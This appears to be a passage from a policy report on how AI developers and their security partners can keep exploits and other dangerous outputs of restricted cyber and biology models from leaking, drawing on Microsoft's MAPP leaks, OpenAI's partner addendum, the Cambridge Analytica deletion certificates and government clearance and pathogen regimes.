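By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had been sent to maintainers by this route. The remaining 4,147 include duplicates and flaws that others had already reported, so fewer than that are still secret. But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. A thief who broke into one of the six firms might find many flaws that no maintainer knows about.

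The flaws that maintainers do know about are piling up too. The May figures below come from a dashboard text that Openwall (2026) quoted.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported bugs with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled to 4,458, some of which are harmless. The November total includes 3,225 reports that had no outside review, and some of these may be false alarms. In October Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service, rated six as minor and had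 yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, put the number of fixes at only 217, a figure that Poireault (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. The 629 figure is therefore the better measure of patches.

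VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates had risen from two to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. That is probably wrong, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. Rediscovery is still a danger. If attackers independently found just 1% of the 4,458 flaws each month, they would have about 45 new ones a month without any leak.

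VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, but that count can't include attacks nobody noticed or flaws that are still secret. Anthropic (2026) said in October that Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

The volume of reports is making it harder to keep flaws secret. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to Cornelißen. A partner that reports one therefore reveals it before a fix exists. This is tolerable if the severity rating is right, but AI models and maintainers often rate severity differently. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

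### Microsoft's early-warning program

Since 2008, Microsoft has shared details of unpatched flaws with security vendors through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Members learn about flaws shortly before the monthly patches come out, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Some also receive proof-of-concept code that demonstrates a flaw. Like a developer that shares a restricted AI model, Microsoft depends on the recipients' promises and security.

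In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized his own code in the public version, which also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used.

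In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member of MAPP, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement (Wee 2012, *MAPP Update*). Microsoft did not explain how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the company had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. SecurityWeek could not reach DPTech for comment.

The 2025 case is less clear. In May a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025). Microsoft (2025) says attackers first tried to exploit the flaw as early as July 7, and attributes the attacks to three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The attackers broke into more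 than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to write the exploits. The timing fits, and the attackers couldn't have learned of the flaw from a patch that wasn't out yet. But they may have found it independently. Childs also has a stake in the answer, because his own organization had known about the flaw since May. And a leak wouldn't explain the whole campaign, because Microsoft's first patch didn't fully fix the flaw and left customers who installed it exposed.

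| Case | Established | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, Remote Desktop | Microsoft found that DPTech had broken its agreement, and expelled it | Why DPTech did it |
| 2021, Exchange email servers | Hackers exploited the flaws around the world | At least two other Chinese members leaked details |
| 2025, SharePoint | Members had details about two weeks before the first known attempts | A member leaked them |

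Microsoft investigated the possible SharePoint leak, but its spokesperson, David Cuddy, would not discuss the findings and mentioned only "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). In July 2025, however, Microsoft restricted what it gives members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. A 2021 Chinese law requires such reports within 48 hours. Members in these countries no longer get proof-of-concept code. Cuddy said they would get a general description when the patch came out, but Microsoft's current rules let them have it six hours earlier. Other members get 24 hours' notice, or five days if they have a good record.

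These limits make sense even if nobody leaked in 2025. The law may require an honest company to report a flaw to its government, and a nondisclosure agreement with Microsoft doesn't excuse it from that duty. AI developers should ask applicants about such laws, as Microsoft does. But they can't copy Microsoft's rule barring companies that sell penetration-testing tools, because penetration testers are among the main users of restricted cyber models. Since developers admit people whose job is to write exploits, they have more reason to care how those people store their work.

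MAPP members must also report to Microsoft 10 and 30 days after each monthly release, and say in the second report which flaws they built protections against. Microsoft can suspend members that don't. An AI developer could similarly ask partners what happened to the flaws they found, and reconsider the access of a partner that fixes few of them.

### Project Glasswing's change of terms

Project Glasswing's members at first couldn't share enough, because their agreements with Anthropic kept findings confidential. According to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), Anthropic began telling partners in May 2026 that they could share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They may now inform other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, the media or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms.

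The change became public on May 18, the day Representative Josh Gottheimer released a letter demanding it. His office credited the letter, but American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that Anthropic had told its partners about the change some days earlier.

Anthropic said that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. A bank has an obvious reason to keep a list of its unrepaired flaws confidential, and everyone who receives the list might leak it.

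Gottheimer argued that secrecy left everyone else exposed. In his letter, reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he gives the example of a large hospital that finds a flaw in software that smaller hospitals also use, but can't warn them without permission to share. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so thousands of smaller banks depended on what it could tell them. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* adds that routing every finding through Anthropic could have created a bottleneck.

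How a partner should handle a flaw depends on whether it can repair the flaw itself. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them all in one release, so it lost little by keeping quiet until then. The hospital in Gottheimer's example can't repair software that belongs to someone else. It should tell the vendor first, then tell other hospitals which product is affected and how to shield it, for example by taking it off the internet until a patch arrives, which they can do without seeing the exploit.

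The new terms are looser than this and let partners share code as well as warnings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that disclosure norms discourage releasing details that others could use in an attack, but each partner decides which details those are. Gottheimer had asked for "an appropriate vetting process" for recipients, and Anthropic's terms leave this to the partners too. The reversal was right, because a warning can't help people at risk if it never reaches them. Anthropic could improve the terms by allowing warnings to be shared freely but requiring anyone who passes on a working exploit to name the recipient and give a reason first.

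### Labels, registers and deletion dates

A partner can start by labeling each output when the model produces it. Many security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means that only the named recipients may see the information, and amber means that it may also go to people in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know. Labels prevent honest mistakes, especially if the email system blocks red files from being sent outside the company, but they don't stop theft.

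The partner also needs a register of its dangerous outputs that lists the location of every copy, everyone who has received one, the status of the patch and a date for deletion. The register would be very useful to an attacker, so the partner should encrypt it and let each tester open only the entries for their own work.

The developer can supervise the register without reading it, using the method behind Anthropic's public ledger. Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, it publishes only a date and a hash of the full description. It adds the severity after the report and usually publishes the description once the deadline has passed. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. If partners sent such hashes to the developer, it could count their open findings and see how long each had been waiting. The developer should record the arrival dates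 itself, because a hash doesn't prove when it was made. It still couldn't detect findings that a dishonest tester never entered in the register.

Working exploits need stricter treatment than descriptions of flaws. A partner can keep exploits on an isolated test network and send other people a rule for detecting the attack. Maintainers are a harder case because they get many doubtful reports and reasonably want proof. Code that crashes the program is often enough to prove a flaw is real, and it is less dangerous than code that takes over the machine. It still isn't harmless, since the code that leaked in 2012 was of this kind.

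Once users have installed the patch, the partner rarely needs the exploit. A sensible rule would be to delete it 30 days after the partner confirms that its own and its clients' systems are patched, unless someone outside the testing team approves an extension. The 30 days shouldn't start when the patch is released, because testers may still need the exploit to check whether the patch works.

Deletion is hard to prove because copies survive in backups, emails and client reports, and sometimes in the developer's own logs. Encrypting each exploit with its own key helps, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. Any copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere remains readable.

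### Canary records

A canary record is a decoy that reveals a leak when somebody uses it. A partner could add an invented flaw to its register, along with the address of a server it monitors. Honest employees have no reason to contact that server, so a visit suggests someone has read the register and is acting on it. The decoy must never reach a real maintainer, who would waste hours investigating it.

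Marking real documents can show whose copy leaked. Suppose a partner sends a report to 100 people and varies its wording slightly in seven places, with two versions of each. That gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough for each person to get a different one. If a copy appears online, the partner can look up who received it. The markers in the 2012 exploit code similarly linked the code to Microsoft's own security team, though Microsoft has not explained how it then identified DPTech as the source.

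A careful thief can defeat these marks by comparing two copies, rewriting the text or, as Williams did, removing anything that identifies the source. Even a good mark shows only which copy leaked, and someone may have stolen that copy from its recipient. A canary won't be triggered if the buyer uses the exploit quietly and ignores the decoy. Canaries are cheap and can expose a careless leak early, but they don't prevent leaks.

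### Biological outputs

A software flaw loses most of its danger once everyone has installed the patch. But if a model helped a laboratory work out how to make a virus spread more easily, the method could remain dangerous for decades. A vaccine or drug might reduce the harm, but it could take years to develop and wouldn't reach everyone. There is also no vendor to notify and no date after which publication becomes safe, so the 30- and 90-day deadlines for software flaws have no equivalent.

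A software exploit works as soon as someone runs it, while a person with a stolen biological protocol still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A leaked protocol therefore gives the authorities more time to react than a leaked exploit, unless it reaches someone who already has a laboratory.

The partner should decide before the work begins which results it would never publish, because scientists normally expect to share their methods and may already have presented them at a conference by the time anyone objects. It can store the critical steps separately from the rest of the protocol so that few people have all of it. It should delete each file once the project no longer needs it, since no patch will ever make the file harmless. If the laboratory has to keep records for safety inspectors or other scientists, one sealed copy is better than several copies on laptops.

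Canary marks also need more care, because changing a temperature or a dose to identify a recipient could ruin an experiment or injure someone. The partner should vary only the wording. Most biological outputs don't need these precautions. A protein designed to bind to a cancer target is usually no more dangerous than other early drug research, and if a laboratory locked up every such file, its staff would soon work around the rules. The partner should apply the strict measures only to the few outputs that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to produce, and someone with biosafety training should decide which those are.

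## What the contract can and cannot secure

A developer can recommend registers and deletion dates, but a partner has to comply only if it has agreed to. The terms that OpenAI's cyber partners sign show in some detail what a developer gets in writing. OpenAI has published them as the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, attached to its application form. In early August 2026 the addendum had six clauses, plus extra terms for government work.

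### OpenAI's cyber addendum

In the opening clause, the company warrants that its answers on the application are "true and correct in all respects" and promises to report material changes. A false answer, or a failure to report in writing that an answer is out of date, is a material breach, which normally lets the other side end a contract. The employee who signs the form vouches for the answers only to the best of their knowledge, but the company is in breach even if it made an honest mistake. This strictness is appropriate because a company that is wrong about its own security can leak as much as one that lies. But the warranty covers only what the form asks, so if the form doesn't ask about background checks, the company has warranted nothing about them.

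The next two clauses restrict partners' use of the models to legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by their own personnel, and prohibit "Cyber Abuse", which OpenAI defines with a list that includes credential theft, denial-of-service attacks and help for sanctioned entities. Authorized testing is exempt as long as it doesn't "enable real-world harm" or give abusers practical help. This exemption is hard to apply when a tester writes an exploit for an authorized job and it enables harm only after someone steals it a month later. OpenAI could argue that the partner broke the rule, and the partner could answer that the work was authorized at the time.

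The fourth clause deals with accounts. Partners may give access only to personnel with a valid need, but the addendum doesn't define "personnel", so it is unclear whether someone hired through a staffing agency counts. Partners are responsible for everything done with their approved credentials, which would include anything done by a thief. They may not pass credentials to third parties, and they need OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the model's capabilities. A partner must notify OpenAI "immediately" if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorized access or use for an unapproved purpose, so the duty covers misuse by a dishonest employee as well as a stolen key.

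Under the fifth clause, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, in its sole discretion, to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions.

In the sixth, the partner indemnifies OpenAI. If someone uses the partner's credentials in violation of the addendum and OpenAI owes other people money as a result, the partner pays it. The usual cap on a customer's liability doesn't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this clause are exempt. US federal agencies generally can't, because the law bars them from promising money that Congress has not appropriated.

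OpenAI adds narrower limits for government work. Contractors may use the models only for the approved government mission, not for their own general corporate security. OpenAI also prohibits offensive operations.

### Changes since August

It is unclear whether OpenAI has changed the addendum. By late November the form had a new name, Request Daybreak Access, and its opening page had one question and no legal terms. Companies could also apply inside OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, have no section on the program.

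Some of the rules around the addendum have changed. OpenAI now defines cyber abuse as compromising an information system, including through dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorization. This definition depends on what the user intended and was allowed to do, so it works better when somebody later steals an exploit. In June, under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a partner was supposed to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. Under OpenAI's onboarding guide, a partner can now use an internal-only project within a larger account.

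The guide also contains the requirements for single sign-on and approved internet addresses, which the August addendum doesn't mention. It is debatable whether these are contract duties, because the service terms oblige customers to follow OpenAI's developer documentation, but the guide is on a separate help site. OpenAI can still enforce the requirements by refusing access, though it might find it harder to claim damages from a partner that ignored them.

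### What the addendum leaves out

OpenAI demands much more evidence from the firms it hires than from the organizations that get access to its cyber models. Its *Professional services security measures* (June 2026) apply to subcontractors that provide services for OpenAI or on its behalf.

| | Cyber partners, August addendum | OpenAI's subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Immediately" | 24 hours |
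| People with access | Personnel with a valid need, using approved user IDs | A named staffing plan, updated within 24 hours of a change |
| Background checks | No requirement | Criminal records wherever the person lived or worked in the past seven years, as far as the law allows |
| Security logs | No requirement | Kept for at least a year and supplied on request |
| Outside assessment | No requirement | Periodic, such as a SOC 2 Type II report |
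| Inspection by OpenAI | No express right | During the contract and for a year afterward |
| Liability | No cap | Remediation costs, subject to any cap in the contract |

As written, only the terms in the first and last rows are stricter for cyber partners. OpenAI relies on the partners' promises and on being able to claim money if they break them, while it can check its subcontractors before anything goes wrong. Ordinary suppliers also face inspections, yearly audits and a 48-hour reporting deadline under OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025).

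The difference is understandable, because OpenAI pays its subcontractors and can dictate terms, while partners are paying customers, and a bank may not want a software vendor's auditors in its offices. But OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* already lets customers audit OpenAI at their own expense where data protection law requires it. OpenAI has no express right to inspect how a bank stores exploits, even though the bank can inspect how OpenAI handles the names of the bank's customers.

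OpenAI could still require an inspection as a condition of further access. This would work on a partner that wants to keep the model, but not on one that has left or that OpenAI has expelled, even though that partner may still hold dangerous files.

Custody of outputs is the largest gap. OpenAI's main services agreement leaves ownership of outputs with the customer, and the addendum sets no rules for storing, passing on or deleting them. The service terms require customers to delete software downloaded from OpenAI when a contract ends, but the addendum has no similar rule for an exploit that the model wrote.

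The indemnity probably doesn't fill this gap either. It covers use of the credentials in violation of the addendum. If a tester creates an exploit through permitted use and then leaves it on an unprotected drive, the partner can argue that nobody misused a credential.

OpenAI's biology terms are better in some respects. OpenAI asks biology partners for insider controls and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's page shows that copies of the form from late June already contained this deadline, so OpenAI could have used it in the August cyber terms instead of "immediately". The biology addendum also has an indemnity, but it lacks the sentence that removes the liability cap, which is odd given how much harm a pathogen could do. Institutions approved for GPT-Rosalind sign separate terms, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

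### Anthropic's public terms

Anthropic discloses less of its program contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, applicants see any additional program terms before they get access and must accept them. Anthropic may suspend or end access with whatever notice those terms provide, which may be none. Security firms that serve clients must also accept a Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In October Anthropic required these firms to confirm six security commitments, but its program guide did not list the commitments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has a right to inspect the firms.

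The public terms are stronger on monitoring because they make Anthropic's data-retention rule part of the contract. Stored records can show what a partner asked for, but not how it used the answer.

Partners in the same program may also have different contracts. When Anthropic merged its programs in October, existing members kept their old terms for the models they were already using. A developer that adds an inspection clause for new applicants still has to negotiate it with existing partners.

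No contract clause can stop a government from ordering a partner to hand over its access, so Anthropic considers the risk that "access could be compelled" when it decides whether to admit an organization.

### Clauses that would fill the gaps

The US Defense Department's contracts contain a useful model for reporting incidents. Under a clause that contractors know as DFARS 7012, a contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting protected defense information must take these steps:

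1. It looks for evidence of what the intruder compromised.
2. It reports to the department within 72 hours of discovering the incident.
3. It sends in any malicious software that it finds and can isolate.
4. It preserves images of the affected systems and the relevant network records for at least 90 days.
5. It gives the department access to further information or equipment for a forensic analysis if asked.

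Subcontractors with protected information have the same duties. Under the department's rules, a report is not in itself evidence that the contractor had poor security. Such a rule matters because a partner that reports a problem to OpenAI may lose its access without a refund, which gives it a reason to delay reporting.

A fixed deadline is easier to enforce than "immediately", since a partner can say that it was still investigating. But 72 hours is too long to wait to report a stolen login, which the developer can disable in seconds. A better clause would require the partner to phone within an hour of suspecting that a login was stolen, send written notice within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. These deadlines start only when the partner notices something, so they wouldn't have helped during the two weeks when the Discord group reportedly used Mythos undetected.

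A developer could add the following clauses:

- The partner keeps records of users, credentials and approvals for at least a year, and preserves everything relevant once an incident begins.
- The developer, or an assessor it chooses, may inspect the restricted workspace, the logs and the register of outputs. This right lasts for a year after access ends. The assessor may hide clients' names from the developer.
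- An annex lists the required controls. The developer can update it, and the partner gets a set period to comply or leave.
- Anyone who receives a working exploit from the partner accepts the same storage and deletion rules. These rules still apply after the contract ends.

OpenAI's subcontractor terms forbid subcontractors from telling outsiders about an incident unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. That rule would be harmful here, because if a partner loses an exploit for somebody else's software, the software's maintainer needs to know at once. The contract should let the partner warn the maintainer without waiting for the AI developer's permission.

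### The deletion certificates in the Cambridge Analytica case

A partner can sign all these clauses and ignore them. Facebook's experience with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica shows the risk of accepting a signature as proof of compliance.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to SCL, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica.

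*The Guardian* reported on this in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and asked everyone involved to delete the data. Cambridge Analytica said in January 2016 that it had done so. Kogan signed a certificate of deletion in June 2016, and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, signed one for SCL in April 2017. Facebook accepted these statements and treated the matter as closed.

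In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies of the data still existed. Facebook waited until then, more than two years after learning of the problem, to send forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office. The auditors left at the request of Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was seeking a warrant to conduct its own search.

The ICO wrote in July 2018 that parts of the data also seemed to have reached other people and systems, which cast doubt on the certificates. In October it fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. It found that Facebook had not suitably checked apps and developers and, after December 2015, had not done enough to make sure the data was deleted. Facebook appealed, then settled and paid without admitting liability. Mark Zuckerberg told US senators in 2018 that taking Cambridge Analytica's word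 had been a mistake.

Facebook's rules for developers already allowed it to audit apps, so a better contract alone would not have solved the problem. Facebook also had to audit promptly, because the data could spread further each month. An early audit might still have missed a copy on a private laptop, but auditors could have compared the certificates with server records, backups and the accounts of former employees, and found out who else had received the data.

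AI developers could easily repeat Facebook's mistake with exploits, which are much smaller than a database of millions of people and easier to hide. OpenAI requires suppliers that process personal data for it to certify that they have deleted the data. Its subcontractors must also document how they disposed of records and supply the evidence on request. A partner that leaves a cyber program should have to do the same for exploits, and list the systems it searched and everyone who received a copy.

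### The False Claims Act and a developer's own remedies

The US government has a stronger way to punish false statements about security. Under the False Claims Act, it can sue a contractor that knowingly misstated its compliance when asking for federal money. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone broke in. It also doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, because "knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the truth and recklessly ignoring it.

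It does have to show that the false statement was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this a demanding standard in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If an agency knew about a violation and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. A developer that tolerates missing controls for years would have similar trouble persuading a court that those controls were essential.

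Whistleblowers usually receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers under the act. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case its former cybersecurity director had brought, and he received $2.61 million. As in the MORSECORP case, the government learned of the problem from the person responsible for security. A contractor that discloses a violation within 30 days and cooperates fully may face double damages instead of triple.

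The act normally doesn't cover a false answer on OpenAI's form, but it might apply to a contractor that uses the model for a government mission and also misstates its security to the agency paying for the work.

For most partners, the developer has to rely on three remedies of its own. Ending access is the fastest and needs no court, but it doesn't recover existing outputs. A lawsuit for damages can take years, and the developer must prove both the breach and the loss. If attackers use an exploit similar to one the partner held, the partner can say that the attackers found the flaw independently. The developer can also damage the partner's reputation by naming it publicly, as Microsoft did with DPTech in 2012. But OpenAI's addendum doesn't give OpenAI the right to publish an expulsion or report it to other developers, so an expelled firm might apply to another program.

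A contract can imitate parts of the False Claims Act. The developer could pay a reward to an employee who reports a false attestation, and require the partner not to retaliate. The developer could also hold a deposit and keep a fixed amount if the partner misses a reporting deadline. U.S. courts generally enforce such a term if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty.

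### When the harm exceeds the partner's assets

An unlimited indemnity is worth no more than the partner can pay, and a leak can cause far more damage than that. In 2017 unknown people published EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Within months, attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, although Microsoft had already released a patch. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya alone at more than $10 billion. A testing firm with 20 employees could not pay 0.1% of that amount.

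Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose better storage costs a firm $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1%. If a leak would cause $500 million in harm, the storage prevents an average of 0.009 × $500 million = $4.5 million in harm each year, far more than it costs. But a firm with $10 million in assets can lose only that much, so its own expected saving is 0.009 × $10 million = $90,000 a year, less than half the cost of the storage. On these figures, liability for damages gives only firms with more than about $22 million to lose a financial reason to buy the better storage.

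These numbers are invented, and many owners would protect dangerous files even without a financial reason to. Still, an indemnity puts the most pressure on large banks, which have other reasons to be careful, and the least on small firms.

The indemnity also covers only what OpenAI owes to third parties. If attackers use a leaked exploit against a hospital that has no legal claim against OpenAI, the hospital gets nothing from the indemnity. It might sue the partner directly, but it would first have to find out where the exploit came from.

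Developers could require partners to carry insurance, which would provide money for damages and give the insurer a reason to check the partner's security. But policies cap payouts, and many exclude large attacks backed by states, which are among the most likely users of a stolen exploit. Requiring a lot of coverage would also shut out small firms. Inspecting those firms or limiting their access to finished findings would probably protect the public better than a promise to pay.

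### Commercial reasons not to end access

The developer may also hesitate to cut off access, its strongest remedy. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco use OpenAI's cyber models to protect their own customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI invites security vendors to build its models into their products and managed services. If it cut off one of these vendors, it would lose revenue and a sales channel, and the vendor's clients could suddenly lose part of their defense.

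Facebook faced a similar conflict. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had enforced its rules for app developers inconsistently, often basing its decisions on whether it benefited financially from the developer. Facebook settled the wider privacy case for $5 billion. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has spared a partner for commercial reasons, but both can act at their own discretion and in private, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

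A contract can make it easier for a developer to resist the pressure to be lenient with important customers. Access could stop automatically if a partner refuses an inspection or misses a reporting deadline, so that nobody has to decide to punish the partner. For lesser breaches, the developer could disable one user or workspace, or move the partner to a lower tier. Someone outside the sales department should make these decisions and record the reasons. A vendor that protects other organizations should also have a backup plan to keep its clients protected if it loses access, so that the developer has one less reason to leave a careless vendor's access open.

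## Checking partners again after access is granted

A developer with the right to inspect its partners needs to keep inspecting them, because the evidence they submit with their applications goes out of date. For example, a bank might truthfully attest in October that its red team logs in with security keys. If by March the administrator who enforced that rule has left and the bank has moved to a login provider that also accepts text-message codes, the attestation is no longer true.

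Staff turnover alone causes many such lapses. If a partner has 75 approved users, the cap in Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a fifth of them leave each year, it has 15 accounts to close each year. Even with a 95% chance of closing each one on time, the chance that at least one stays open too long is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

A sale can change a partner much more. The buyer of a testing firm gets its staff, contracts and stored exploits. The buyer may also connect the firm's network to its own, and may answer to a different government. The firm's accreditation is still genuine, but it isn't evidence that the buyer can be trusted.

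A partner can also stop meeting the requirements without changing anything, because the requirements can change. Elevate Consult's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme (CSP) Assessment Services* warns banks that the 2026 rules of the payment-messaging network Swift can make a compliant institution non-compliant even if its systems stay the same. AI models change faster than payment systems. A partner whose storage was secure enough for the outputs of last year's model may need more secure storage for those of a model that writes working exploits.

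Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. The US government rechecks contractors that hold classified information and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and Swift rechecks the banks that use its network.

### Facility clearances for classified work

A company that needs classified information for a US government contract must first get a facility clearance, which is a decision that the company as a whole can be trusted with such information. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes the decision as follows:

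1. A government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company. A company can't apply just because a clearance would be good for business.
2. The company discloses its foreign owners, directors, debts and income.
3. DCSA judges whether a foreign interest could control or influence the company. If so, the company has to limit that influence, for example by appointing outside directors whom the government approves. In stronger cases, US citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights.
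4. The company's senior manager, its security officer and its insider-threat official get personal clearances. The insider-threat official runs a program that collects warning signs about employees from different departments and acts on them.
5. The company signs a security agreement with the government.

The clearance has no fixed end date, so the government relies on later checks. The company must report a change of owner or senior managers, and it must tell DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer. DCSA can then decide on safeguards before the buyer takes control.

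At least once a year, the company also inspects itself and writes a report on what it found and fixed. The senior manager certifies to DCSA that this has happened. DCSA also reviews the company's security itself, usually with notice. Its staff interview employees and examine how the company handles classified material, then rate the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory.

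A company that fails badly can lose its clearance and become ineligible for classified work, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the think tank RAND (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Employees who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison.

AI developers could fairly easily copy the requirements for early notice of a sale and a named insider-threat official. Self-inspection alone is less convincing, because the thief at Trenchant was the general manager, the kind of person who would sign the yearly certificate.

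### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program covers US laboratories that possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and botulinum neurotoxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it with the Agriculture Department's inspection service. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possesses these pathogens or toxins and added FBI checks on individuals.

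A laboratory registers its agents, the rooms where it keeps them and the people who may handle them, and names a responsible official. The registration lasts up to three years. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and terrorism records for facts that legally bar access, such as a serious conviction. Each person's approval also expires after three years at most, so everyone has to be checked again.

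The laboratory keeps an inventory of the agents in long-term storage and a record of who had access to them. It has to audit the affected inventory when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss. Material easily goes missing at these times, and a yearly check could come months too late. The laboratory also inspects its own rooms and holds security drills every year.

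Government inspectors also visit, and may come without notice. Afterward they review their observations and documents, decide which rules the laboratory broke and how seriously, and send it a report. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to finish this within 30 business days, and it sends an urgent finding within 10 if a violation is an immediate threat. According to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the response to a violation can go as far as immediately stopping some or all of the laboratory's work.

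In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations, more than a third of them academic, and conducted 196 inspections. It had 8,902 people with active FBI assessments and denied access to 18. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses turned out to be record-keeping errors. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but two organizations were on corrective action plans, and it referred 14 security matters to the FBI.

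These figures show that the program corrects laboratories far more often than it expels them. They don't rule out theft, because an inventory can miss a small one, as the Sandia team warned at Fort Detrick. The FBI check looks for legal bars to access, so a scientist like Bruce Ivins, with no criminal record, could pass it.

Even a well-established inspector can be slow. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports, which took 19 business days on average. It sent 88% on time, down from 100% in each of the three previous years, because a government shutdown limited its work for 43 days. The two urgent findings took four and eight business days, which would be too slow a response to a stolen login.

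### Swift's rules for its customers

Swift is the closest match to an AI developer, because it is a private company that sets security rules for the organizations that use its service. It is a customer-owned cooperative that carries payment instructions and other financial messages between about 12,000 institutions. In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and used the bank's Swift credentials to send false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole about $81 million.

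The thieves didn't need to break into Swift's central network, because a customer's weak security was enough. Swift responded with a set of mandatory controls, which Swift's *Customer Security Programme* describes. The cycle repeats every year:

1. Swift updates the controls. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory ones, according to Deloitte, compared with 16 mandatory ones in 2017.
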